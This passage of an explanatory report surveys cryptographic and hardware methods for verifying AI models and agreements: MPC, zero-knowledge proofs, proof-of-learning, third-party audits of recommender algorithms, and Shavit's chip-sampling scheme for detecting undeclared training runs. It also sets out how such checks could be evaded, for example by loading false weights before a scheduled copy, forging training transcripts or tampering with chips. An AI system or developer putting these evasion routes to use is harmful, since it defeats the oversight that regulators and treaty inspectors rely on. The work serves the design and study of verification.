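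These ratings concern privacy, and verification is an additional requirement. The Royal Society noted that a client who sends homomorphically encrypted data to a server may find it hard to check that the server ran the promised calculation. It did not rate zero-knowledge proofs, and proof-of-learning did not yet exist.

In September 2022 the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published *Privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs)* (2022), draft guidance that covered zero-knowledge proofs. The ICO gave no maturity ratings of its own, but advised organisations to judge maturity by how well a technology scales, what its users must trust and how well it resists attack. The standards it listed for MPC were 2021 recommendations from the IEEE (an engineers' association) and the UN's telecommunications agency. For homomorphic encryption, it listed a standard written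 by the research community. For enclaves, it listed a draft from the internet's main standards body and said that industry groups were working on others.

Zero-knowledge proofs had a community reference document and an international standard, but the standard covers only proofs of identity. An AI inspector would need proofs that a program ran correctly. The ICO's guidance gave similarly modest examples, such as proving one's age or solvency, and did not mention proof-of-learning.

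When it published the draft, the ICO (2022) said that use of these technologies was "in its early stages". The draft warned that people without enough expertise could make mistakes that undermine the protection, and suggested that they buy a supported product instead. It described fully homomorphic encryption as unsuitable for real-time analysis. It also said the law did not require organisations to adopt the newest methods, particularly impractical ones.

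Official statisticians were at a similar point. The UN Committee of Experts on Big Data's *UN PET Lab* (2022), slides from that September, lists a handbook on privacy-preserving methods, first published in 2018, and a new edition with case studies. The committee was also running experiments and offering training courses with OpenMined. Four months later, the Royal Society's *Public sector needs to adopt Privacy Enhancing Technologies to unlock lifesaving data* (2023) described adoption as limited and called for common standards and a national strategy. Both documents were about sharing ordinary records, which is far easier than checking a frontier model.

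The ICO's later guidance, *How can PETs help with data protection compliance?*, still warns that some of the technologies may be immature in scale, standards and resistance to attack. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Cryptography and Computer Security* (2026) adds an economic obstacle, which is that companies whose business depends on reading all their customers' data would have to pay for the new methods, while the customers would get most of the benefit. It also predicts that policymakers and regulators will be slow to trust mathematics that most people find counterintuitive.

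### Who relied on them outside AI

The first large practical use of MPC was an auction among Danish sugar beet farmers in January 2008. The farmers had contracts that fixed how much each could deliver to Danisco, their only buyer. After the European Union cut its support for the crop, the contracts needed to move to the farms that could use them most profitably.

In *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*, Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues explain why it was hard to find an auctioneer. A bid reveals a farmer's finances and productivity, and Danisco could have used that knowledge when it renegotiated the contracts. The farmers could not run the auction without Danisco, because it administered the contracts, some of which secured farmers' debts to it. Hiring a consultancy would have been very expensive, and the two sides would still have had to agree on its security rules.

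Danisco, the growers' association and the research team acted as auctioneer together. Each farmer stated how much he would buy or sell at every possible price, in a form that let the three compute shares but that none of them could read. They added up total demand and total supply at each price, then had to find the price at which the two were equal.

Demand falls and supply rises as the price goes up, so the three parties first compared total demand with total supply at the middle price. If demand was larger, the price they were looking for lay in the upper half of the list, and otherwise in the lower half. They repeated this on the remaining half until one price was left, which would take ten comparisons for a list of 1,024 prices. They could safely announce the results of the comparisons, because anyone who knows the final price can work them out.

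According to ERCIM News' *Trading Sugar Beet Quotas*, 1,200 farmers took part and the computation took about thirty minutes. Running a neural network takes much more computation. ResNet50, the image classifier that researchers ran under MPC in 2020, makes millions of comparisons to classify one picture.

Participants in the auction really relied on the cryptography, but under fairly mild security assumptions. The organisers assumed that none of the three parties would actively cheat, and chose a protocol with semi-honest security. Bogetoft and colleagues describe the protocol as a way to "choose not to know" the bids, which spared each party the responsibility for guarding them. In a survey, 78 per cent of the farmers agreed that it was important to keep their bids confidential, but the researchers acknowledge that a major attraction was having a cheap electronic exchange, whether or not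 it was secure.

In 2011, 17 Estonian information-technology and telecoms firms used MPC to compare financial figures without showing them to competitors, according to the Royal Society. They uploaded the figures to three parties running Sharemind, an MPC system from Cybernetica, and the processing took two minutes. Other uses of Sharemind, with hundreds of thousands of records, took hours. Riivo Talviste of Cybernetica later surveyed the field in a chapter that covered only applications run on real data, leaving out prototypes and simulations.

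Some of these techniques had been used on government data by the end of 2022. Researchers used Sharemind to study Estonians' tax and education records. The US Census Bureau protected the 2020 census with differential privacy, though the ICO notes that people must still trust the bureau, because it holds the true answers and adds the noise itself. In England's National Health Service, different departments replace a patient's number with different codes. A tool using partial homomorphic encryption converts one department's code into another's without revealing the patient's number, so researchers with permission can link the records.

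Zero-knowledge proofs had their clearest test in cryptocurrency. Zcash, launched in 2016, lets users prove that they can afford a payment without revealing their balance. Anyone able to forge such a proof could spend money they do not have. These proofs cover statements about only a handful of numbers, whereas even a small image classifier performs many millions of multiplications.

Zero-knowledge proofs were still experimental in arms control in 2026. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, experimental systems have used them to track changes in the status of tactical nuclear warheads while hiding sensitive military details, but no formal treaty has adopted them.

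### First trials on deployed AI systems

The first attempts to open a deployed AI system to outsiders in this way concerned social media recommendation algorithms, which decide what each user sees. OpenMined's *Announcing our partnership with Twitter to advance algorithmic transparency* describes the aim as letting outside researchers study machine-learning systems without exposing the data or the models to them. Twitter's *Investing in privacy enhancing tech to advance transparency in ML* shows that the work was still at an early stage in 2022. The company had not yet shared its actual data, but hoped to do so later so that outsiders could eventually study the same data as its own analysts.

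A larger project followed from the Christchurch Call, an agreement by governments, companies and civil-society groups to act against extremist content online after the 2019 attacks on two mosques in New Zealand. Members wanted to know whether recommendation algorithms helped to radicalise people. The UK government's *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, a case study of OpenMined's software, describes complex negotiations over access. The companies had legitimate worries about privacy, security and trade secrets, and the information was often in physically protected facilities. *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*, a report on those discussions, notes that governments often had to mediate.

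In September 2022 the leaders of New Zealand and France announced the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes. New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter backed it, and OpenMined was to build the tools. RNZ (2022) noted that Facebook and Google were missing. OpenMined put Microsoft's pledge at $500,000, far less than the cost of training a frontier model. The partners planned to build and test the technology before anyone set up a permanent system for independent studies.

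Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter that October disrupted the plan. The NZ Herald reported that one of his first actions was to dismiss the company's head of legal and people from the team responsible for machine-learning ethics and transparency. The software was unaffected, but access depended on the cooperation of the company being studied. At the end of 2022 the initiative had backers and a plan but no results yet.

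They came from the first phase, in 2023. OpenDP, a differential privacy software project, describes how LinkedIn made about 70 million rows of data from its working recommendation algorithm available for remote queries. The rows recorded impressions, or times when the algorithm showed something to a user. Outside researchers wrote their queries in PySyft without handling the rows themselves, and OpenDP's software protected individual users in the results. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports a second audit of this kind at the French video platform Dailymotion. Beers and Toner also count a collaboration with Twitter among the pilots, which they regard as the first use of an integrated privacy-preserving access tool for outside research on social media platforms.

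The pilots showed that outsiders could study a deployed algorithm's behaviour without copying the underlying data. But neither PySyft nor OpenDP can prove that the data is complete or comes from the live system, so the researchers had to trust the company on both points. The setup also did little to hide the researchers' queries from the platform, which could read them before approving them. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025) still described this first phase as the first deployment of its kind on multiple platforms.

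Later trials were designed to hide the questions too. The Gemini tests of August 2026, which followed a 2024 rehearsal by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, went well beyond any 2022 prototype because they ran on a commercial language model at a practical speed. But the model was small, and those involved described the tests as a pilot, whereas a regulator who licensed a model based on such a test would be relying on it for a real decision.

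### The missing chain of evidence

Ideally, a regulator would receive a single record showing that a declared training run on a declared dataset produced a certain set of weights, and that those weights got a certain score on a test and produced the answers customers receive. At the end of 2022, techniques could provide partial evidence for several of these steps, but no system connected them all.

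The techniques were best connected at deployment, where Kang and colleagues' proofs could link a test score and a customer's answer to the same published commitment. This worked for a small image classifier, but nothing linked the commitment to the data or the training run.

Proof-of-learning was supposed to supply that earlier part of the record, but its training log holds the weights at full precision, while a proof of inference commits to a rounded copy. Suppose one weight is 0.7204 in the log. With an offset of 128 and a scale of 0.01, the rounded copy stores it as 200, which stands for 0.72. The two files have different hashes, and an outsider cannot tell from the hashes whether the second file is a rounded copy of the first or a different model.

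A proof could settle this by showing, for every weight w and its stored value q, that

|w − (q − z)s| ≤ s/2,

where z is the offset and s the scale. Here the difference is 0.0004 and the limit is 0.005, so the weight passes. That is one small check per weight, far less work than proving an answer. But the proof would also have to match both files to their published hashes, which is slow with the usual hash functions.

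The start of the record was even weaker, because neither a hash of the dataset nor a flawless training log could show that the developer used only the declared data.

A system that combined the methods would also depend on the assumptions of each. If an enclave certified the training and a zero-knowledge proof covered each answer, a customer checking claims about the training data would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

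Part of the explanation is that few people worked on the problem. In October 2022 the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports early-stage technology, hosted cryptographers, security engineers and AI researchers in San Francisco. In *Foresight Crypto, AI, and Security Workshop*, Duettmann and King described work combining these fields as "nascent" and underfunded, and said specialists in each field tended to overlook it. Staff from OpenAI and Anthropic attended, and one project from the meeting concerned zero-knowledge machine learning.

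Techniques now exist for linking some stages of AI development in small models. ZKAudit connects a committed dataset to the trained weights, though only for small image classifiers. Stanford researchers are developing training pipelines that log each intermediate step so that users can verify the process. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review places these pipelines among defences still in their early stages. The Gemini tests did not link the tested weights to the deployed ones.

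Verification was further along for photographs than for AI models. The Stanford review describes a provenance scheme in which a verified camera authenticates the original picture and zero-knowledge proofs show that every later edit was permitted, without requiring trust in the editing software. A similar record for an AI model would start with datasets instead of a camera and cover training steps instead of edits. But cropping a photograph is a single short calculation, while a training run can have many thousands of steps, each changing every weight.

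## Why governance scholars found the techniques promising but distant

Few AI governance scholars wrote about these tools, and the researchers who built them rarely discussed treaties. Before 2023, the main discussion was in four reports, none of which was primarily about cryptographic checks on AI.

### Four reports from one small circle

Garfinkel's survey came first. It grew out of a 2016 workshop on blockchains at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and he wrote most of it in 2017, although it appeared in 2021. About one of its 92 pages concerns checks on international agreements, and a single paragraph in an appendix applies the idea to AI.

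Garfinkel reasoned that monitoring a treaty is surveillance of a state, so a method for private surveillance should work for treaties too. In his version for crime, companies keep their own customers' data, and a government agency writes a program that looks for signs of an offence. An independent body tests how often the program flags innocent people. The agency and the companies then run the program together under secure multiparty computation (MPC), and the agency receives only a list of suspects. It needs a judge's approval to see more. A treaty inspectorate could take the agency's place and learn only whether a state had complied. Garfinkel thought this would require extremely large advances in both AI and private computing.

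In 2020 Brundage and colleagues made ten recommendations for making developers' claims easier to check. One was that developers should build and share tools for privacy-preserving machine learning, which includes methods such as MPC and homomorphic encryption. They added, in a single sentence, that encrypted computation could let a developer share a sensitive model with auditors more securely.

Mittelsteadt (2021) asked how a state could show that AI does not control the decision to fire in armed drones and similar machines. He proposed dividing a drone's software into "quarantine zones", which stay closed and are assumed to contain AI, and "verification zones", which inspectors may read. The weapons controls would be in a verification zone, behind a checkpoint that filters incoming instructions. An inspector would trace where the order to fire can come from. The drone would fail the inspection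 if the order can come from a quarantine zone, and pass if it can come only from a human operator, through code the inspector has read.

The owner could change the software as soon as the inspectors left, so Mittelsteadt suggested that the inspectors keep a hash of the approved code and that a device on the drone regularly compute and broadcast a new hash. He also considered obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still runs but people cannot read it. He cited an estimate from DARPA, the US military's research agency, that the best such methods took about a day to crack. He named neither MPC nor zero-knowledge proofs, and his scheme protects secrets mainly by limiting what the inspector reads.

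Scharre and Lamberth wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They compared past agreements that held with ones that collapsed, and listed four ways to check an agreement on military AI. States could inspect software, limit features that anyone can see, regulate how machines visibly behave, or control the chips. Limiting visible features would mean, for example, banning all small armed drones instead of only the intelligent ones. For software inspections, they wrote that progress in "privacy-preserving software verification" might one day make it possible to confirm a program's behaviour without exposing private information. An endnote cites the 2020 paper on structured transparency and Mittelsteadt's report, but the main text does not mention MPC or zero-knowledge proofs.

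A small circle of people wrote these reports. Brundage attended the 2016 workshop, and Mittelsteadt thanked him for his comments. Scharre, Trask and Bluemke co-wrote the 2020 report, and Trask and Bluemke also wrote the structured transparency paper with Garfinkel. Their shared view that the techniques were promising but distant is therefore closer to one considered opinion than to four independent ones.

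### The case for promise

Together, the four reports supply the premises of the argument for these techniques, though none makes the argument in full. Secrecy stops states and companies from accepting checks, cryptography can in theory check any computation without exposing it, and the overhead of doing so was falling.

Concerns about secrecy have blocked inspections. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recounts that the Soviet Union rejected them in its first nuclear arms agreements with the United States because it feared espionage. Garfinkel points to the agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, where intrusive inspections made negotiations harder and making them less intrusive could also reduce assurance.

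Yet rivals have also accepted a great deal of exposure. Later treaties gave Washington and Moscow between 10 and 28 inspections a year, and each told the other where its nuclear missiles were. CNAS therefore suggested that states might decide assurance is worth the exposure, and so have less need for cryptography. But missile inspectors mostly counted objects and measured their length, which gave a rival's engineers little help. An inspector who copied a model's weights would have the model itself, so the case for privacy is stronger for AI than it was for missiles.

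Garfinkel's deeper concern was that some of the private information that matters most before a war, such as how much a state would risk to get its way, is not in any file a program could search. He therefore thought non-intrusive inspection was not especially likely to do much to help states cooperate, even in the long run. He still considered it worth studying because the problems are so large.

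Secure multiparty computation and zero-knowledge proofs can provably handle any function that a computer can calculate, but both start from data that somebody supplies. A state could feed forged records into Garfinkel's monitoring program, and the program would correctly report that the forged records contain no violation. AI suits these methods better than most subjects because a model is already a file and using it is a computation. Even so, an inspector needs some physical evidence that a given machine is running that file.

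Estimated proving times for a small image classifier fell from days to minutes between 2020 and 2022, but models were growing too. By the figures in Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Google's PaLM of 2022 took about eight times as much computing as OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020. If computing power grows a hundredfold per decade, as Garfinkel reported, it grows only about 2.5-fold in two years, so at those rates faster chips alone would never have caught up with the growth in models. The hope lay in better proving methods, which had produced most of the speedup, and in checking only a sample of a model's answers.

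### The case for distance

Training a large model under MPC was unaffordable at the thousandfold overhead that Garfinkel reported, and Shavit judged in March 2023 that cryptographic methods were "nonviable" for checking rules on large training runs. But a secret test of a finished model, with 100 short questions, takes so little ordinary computing that a government could afford even a very large overhead. States do pay for assurance. Baker puts the 2022 verification budget of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, at about $150 million. However, Garfinkel pointed out that somebody must want the privacy enough to pay for it, and a company can often let in a trusted auditor for much less.

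Scale also looked discouraging for large language models. GPT-3 was about 500 times as large as the largest language model run under MPC and nearly 90,000 times as large as the largest model covered by a zero-knowledge proof. But the arms-control scholars were mostly thinking about weapons, and a drone that recognises vehicles may need only a small image classifier. Researchers could already run ResNet-50, with 24 million weights, under MPC in less than a minute. Even so, a drone's owner has no reason to compute jointly with a rival during a mission, and nobody outside receives the drone's outputs or a proof of them. An inspector would need to know which software is on the drone, which depends on access to the hardware.

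Brundage and colleagues worried more about skills. They wrote that few AI developers could implement privacy-preserving methods, that large technology companies with their own cryptographers had done most of the work, and that there were no agreed standards for comparing new techniques. They also noted that what non-experts mean by "private" may differ from what a method guarantees. Software packages can hide much of the difficulty of implementing these methods. Kang and colleagues built their proofs with an existing package, and Danish sugar beet farmers used MPC in 2008 without having to understand it. A treaty requires more, because each side must be able to confirm that the other's software has no trapdoor. Mittelsteadt proposed that rival states do the research together from the start so that each would trust the result.

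A harder problem is that a proof covers a computation, whereas the public wants to know whether a system is safe. Brundage and colleagues observed that narrow properties are easier to verify than general ones, and that the general ones usually matter more to society. An agreement need not mention safety in general, however. CNAS found that simple rules, such as the bans on poison gas and blinding lasers, tend to last longer than complicated ones, and a limit on computing power or on a test score is fairly simple. Shavit lists several things that inspectors could check:

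- the total computing used for training
- the kind of data, such as whether it includes code for breaking into computers
- the share of training done by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards
- the finished model's scores on agreed tests

Shavit concedes that nobody could yet reliably predict what a model would be able to do from how much training it received, so a limit on training might stop harmless models and allow dangerous ones.

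Inspection results can also go out of date quickly. CNAS pointed out that a state can update its software after the inspectors leave far more easily than it can build missiles. Continuous monitoring would catch the change, but if one side improved its software on the eve of a conflict, an automatic alert could lead the other to conclude that the first side was cheating.

New security technology has also been slow to spread. Garfinkel dates public-key encryption, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, to 1973. Intelligence and police agencies resisted its spread until the late 1990s. The first large practical use of MPC came 26 years after Yao's 1982 paper. In Estonia, researchers built an MPC system that could detect value-added tax fraud by comparing companies' declared sales and purchases without exposing them, but the government did not adopt it. Disarmament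 is slow too. Mittelsteadt notes that the United States was still making the changes the Chemical Weapons Convention required more than two decades after joining it in 1997.

Some cryptography has spread faster. Garfinkel reports that the number of people using end-to-end encrypted messaging may have risen by more than a billion in 2016, largely because WhatsApp turned it on for everybody. WhatsApp could do this because it controlled the software at both ends, whereas no single party controls both sides of a treaty. Baker found that every strong system of nuclear inspection replaced a weaker one. American and Soviet inspectors, for instance, dealt with medium-range missiles before long-range ones. He concluded that states should set up a limited system for AI early, so that they could expand it quickly if the political will appeared.

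Even an efficient, widely used proof would cover only what a developer declares. Nuclear inspections had the same weakness before the 1990s. States that had promised not to build nuclear weapons reported where they held nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors were good at checking the accounts at those sites. The agency aims for a 90 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of the most sensitive material from a declared site. But the system was not designed to find secret sites and repeatedly missed them. Iraq came close to making nuclear weapons at such sites while it was under inspection.

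Governments responded with agreements called Additional Protocols, under which inspectors can visit a much wider range of places, often at 24 hours' notice. Baker finds no known major failures where these are in force. He adds that the inspectors still depend on tips from national intelligence agencies to learn where to look. The agencies also need the inspectors, because other governments may not believe an accusation based on one country's intelligence. This history suggests that checks on declared activity are useful only alongside some way of finding undeclared activity.

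### Counting chips to find undeclared runs

Brundage and colleagues suggested a method called compute accounting in 2020. An auditor compares the computing power an organisation has with the amount its declared projects used, and a large gap points to undeclared work.

Suppose a company owns 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips and reports on a 90-day period, for a total of 900,000 available chip-days. It declares 500,000 for training, 250,000 for serving customers and 50,000 as idle, which leaves 100,000 unexplained. By Shavit's figures, training PaLM would take about 29,600 chip-days on H100s working at full speed, so the company could have used the unexplained chip-days to train a model of that size three times.

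Even honest accounts would not balance exactly. Chips calculate at different levels of precision, so their operation counts are not comparable. Developers also mix several types of chip and often start from an older model that was trained in an earlier project. In the example, a 10 per cent error is 90,000 chip-days, enough to hide the training of three models the size of PaLM. Brundage and colleagues therefore asked for one laboratory to try very precise accounting on a single project and did not recommend making it compulsory. They were also unsure who should see the results.

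Their version relied on records the company kept itself. Shavit proposed in 2023 that the chips keep them instead. Software built into each chip would interrupt the chip at random moments and copy the part of the model's weights it held. The developer would store the copy, and the chip would store a hash of it. The timing must be random because a developer who knew the schedule could load false weights just before each copy.

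For each training run, the developer would also keep a transcript of the data, settings and checkpoints, much as in proof-of-learning. Inspectors would choose chips at random, read the hashes and ask for a transcript that leads to the matching weights. Countries that make advanced chips would track them from the factory, so that nobody could stockpile them secretly. CNAS had already noted that few companies could make such chips. In 2020 the United States restricted the use of American manufacturing equipment, which cut off the Chinese company Huawei from advanced chips made in Taiwan. CNAS also warned that such restrictions push countries to build their own chip industries, which would make later tracking harder.

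Shavit calculated how many chips the inspectors would have to examine. Suppose a rule forbids runs larger than PaLM's, and a developer with 100,000 H100s secretly uses twice that much computing. The excess alone would occupy about 990 chips for 30 days, or roughly 1 chip in 100. If each chip copies its weights once every ten days on average, 95 per cent of those 990 would hold at least one incriminating hash. A chip picked at random then has a chance of about 0.0094 of exposing the run. After s chips, the chance that the inspectors have missed it is

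(1 − 0.0094)^s.

They would have to examine 244 chips a month, or about 3,000 a year, to bring this chance down to 10 per cent. Larger runs are easier to catch because they occupy more chips. For a limit of about 10²⁵ operations, roughly four times the computing used to train PaLM, Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could cover ten million chips worldwide, compared with the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

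The plan had gaps, most of which Shavit acknowledged. Developers already owned hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. The same chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, which the built-in software could not easily distinguish from AI training, so some chips would have to be exempt. An owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, and Shavit relied on inspectors to spot the damage afterwards. He thought it plausible that a developer could not invent a false transcript for the same weights, but he did not prove it. Other researchers had shown the year before that the original security claim for proof-of-learning did not hold.

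Baker compared a similar plan with the nuclear record and was cautiously optimistic. He roughly estimated that the direct cost of inspecting data centres would be no more than states already accept for nuclear sites. States would have to reveal where their data centres are, but nearly all have done so for their nuclear power facilities. His optimism depended on methods, still to be developed, for inspecting chips without exposing the owner's data and software.

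Cryptography plays a smaller part in these 2023 proposals than Garfinkel had imagined. Hashes and signatures protect the records, but the evidence about undeclared work comes from counting and inspecting physical objects.

### How the forecast had fared by 2026

Overhead and scale turned out to be the weakest reasons for expecting a long wait. In November 2026 Anthropic's FlashProve produced a zero-knowledge proof for Llama 4 Maverick in about a minute. Four years earlier, the largest model with a comparable proof had been MobileNet v2. Llama 4 Maverick has about 200,000 times as many weights, or about 8,500 times as many counting only the weights each token uses. Computing power growing at the rate Garfinkel described would have allowed a model about six times as large. Better methods account for most of the difference, as the optimists had hoped. MPC and training have not improved as much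 as they hoped. MPC still slows inference a thousandfold or more, and nobody has proved a training run of a leading model.

The other obstacles remain, because faster proofs do not help with judging safety or finding undeclared models. The August 2026 trials on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which came closest to the private tests that early scholars imagined, relied on secure enclaves.

Recent plans for international agreements follow the approach Shavit and Baker took in 2023. A 2025 report by Baker, Brundage and colleagues describes six largely independent layers of verification. One consists of security features in the AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Zero-knowledge proofs are not a separate layer. Harack and colleagues and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also rely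 mainly on hardware records and repeated computation.

Baker and colleagues wrote sixteen months before FlashProve, but a faster proof would hardly have changed their design, because the layers have to cover what a state tries to hide. An employee can report an undeclared project, which no proof can do. The six layers are also a plan rather than a working system. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify compliance if research on the remaining problems makes significant progress.

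Companies have given selected outsiders inside access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic cannot veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

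In 2020, Brundage and colleagues had recommended research on giving outside auditors privileged, secure access to a developer's secrets, as a separate proposal from encrypted computation. They noted that somebody would have to pay the auditors and hold them to account. Such auditors can make judgements for which nobody has a formula. In November 2026 METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. No proof system could have produced that estimate, because it depends on deciding which evidence matters.

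In the same assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's reading of documents they cannot see. Structured transparency was meant to solve this oversight problem. A proof that anyone could check would solve part of it when the claim is narrow enough to write as a calculation.

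Agreed access also depends on goodwill. It can work between a company and a nonprofit in the same country, but a government is very unlikely to let a rival's inspectors work in its military laboratories as if they were staff. Cryptographic checks would be most valuable between such rivals, but these rivals are also the most likely to hide a data centre and the slowest to agree on a common system.
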